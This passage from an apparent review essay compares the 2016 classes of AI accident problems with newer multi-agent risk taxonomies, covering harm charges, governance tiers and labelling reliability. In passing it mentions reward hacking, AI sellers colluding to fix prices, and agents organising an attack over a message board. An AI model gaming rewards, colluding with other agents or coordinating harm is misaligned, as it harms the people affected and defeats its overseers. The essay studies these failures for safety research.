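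Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the 2016 problems but measure safety for a whole population of agents. They give each interaction a probability $p$ of being beneficial. With their standard values, the two participants expect to share a surplus of

$$S=2p-(1-p),$$

and the expected harm to everyone else is $E=2(1-p)$. If $p=0.6$, both $S$ and $E$ equal 0.8. Each participant gains 0.4 and ignores the harm, which is a side effect in the 2016 sense.

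The obvious remedy, charging participants for the harm, did not change the average risk of harm per accepted interaction when Aiersilan and Savitt applied it aggressively in a simulation. The simulated agents followed fixed rules, so the charge did not affect what they did, but it lowered the population's total payoff from +262 to −67. The formulas can also charge for the same harm twice. If both participants are charged the full 0.8, each ends up with −0.4, and the charges total 1.6 for harm of 0.8. Penalties for joint damage had the same fault in the floor example.

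Other schemes are organised by scale or by type of message. Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI: A Governance Framework for Distributional AGI Safety*, describe three tiers of risk. The middle tier covers failures caused by the pattern of interaction itself within a group of agents. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes a scheme that covers only errors that occur when one agent passes information to another, such as missing data or a reference whose meaning drifts.

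### Whether to extend or replace the five classes

The best reason to keep the five classes is that they correspond to things a designer can change, such as the objective, the monitoring, the limits on exploration and the choice of training partners. Most of the remedies tested so far, from shields to critics that expose reward hacking, are multi-agent versions of remedies for one of the five. The classes also still describe much of what goes wrong inside each agent. Hammond and colleagues deliberately leave these problems out of their 2025 taxonomy, which they describe as complementary to surveys of single systems, so adopting it alone would mean ignoring those problems.

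Extending the list works less well when examining a single agent would not reveal a mistake by its designer. Each driving model followed the correct rule, and each suspect in the prisoner's dilemma made the right choice for themselves. Calling the driving case a distributional shift is accurate, but it suggests training one agent more, when an agreement about which side to use would be simpler.

The 2025 categories also show that some remedies can backfire. A message channel would probably have let the driving models clear the road, but it would also make it easier for two sellers to fix prices, and a message board allowed OpenAI's agents to organise an attack. A designer needs to ask whether people want the agents to cooperate before deciding whether to open or close the channel, and the five classes give no reason to ask this.

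Adding "multi-agent risks" as a sixth class seems the weakest option, because interaction between agents changes all five existing classes. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, similarly called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in their own right.

Classifying each accident by both its 2016 class and its multi-agent category would be more useful. The driving failure is then a distributional shift and miscoordination, while algorithmic price-fixing is collusion and, if the seller did not want it, a side effect. The 2016 label points to what a designer could change in one agent, and the multi-agent label to what has to change between agents. The governance tiers of Reid and colleagues add who could make the change. False permission passed from one agent to another would still need its own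 entry.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows more than one label per failure because several causes often interact, but this makes labels harder to assign consistently. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) used AI agents to tag its long records and acknowledges that they may have missed failures. Cemri and colleagues tested whether different people would give the same failure the same label. Neither Amodei and colleagues nor Hammond and colleagues did this for their categories, so it is unclear how often two investigators would classify the same accident alike.
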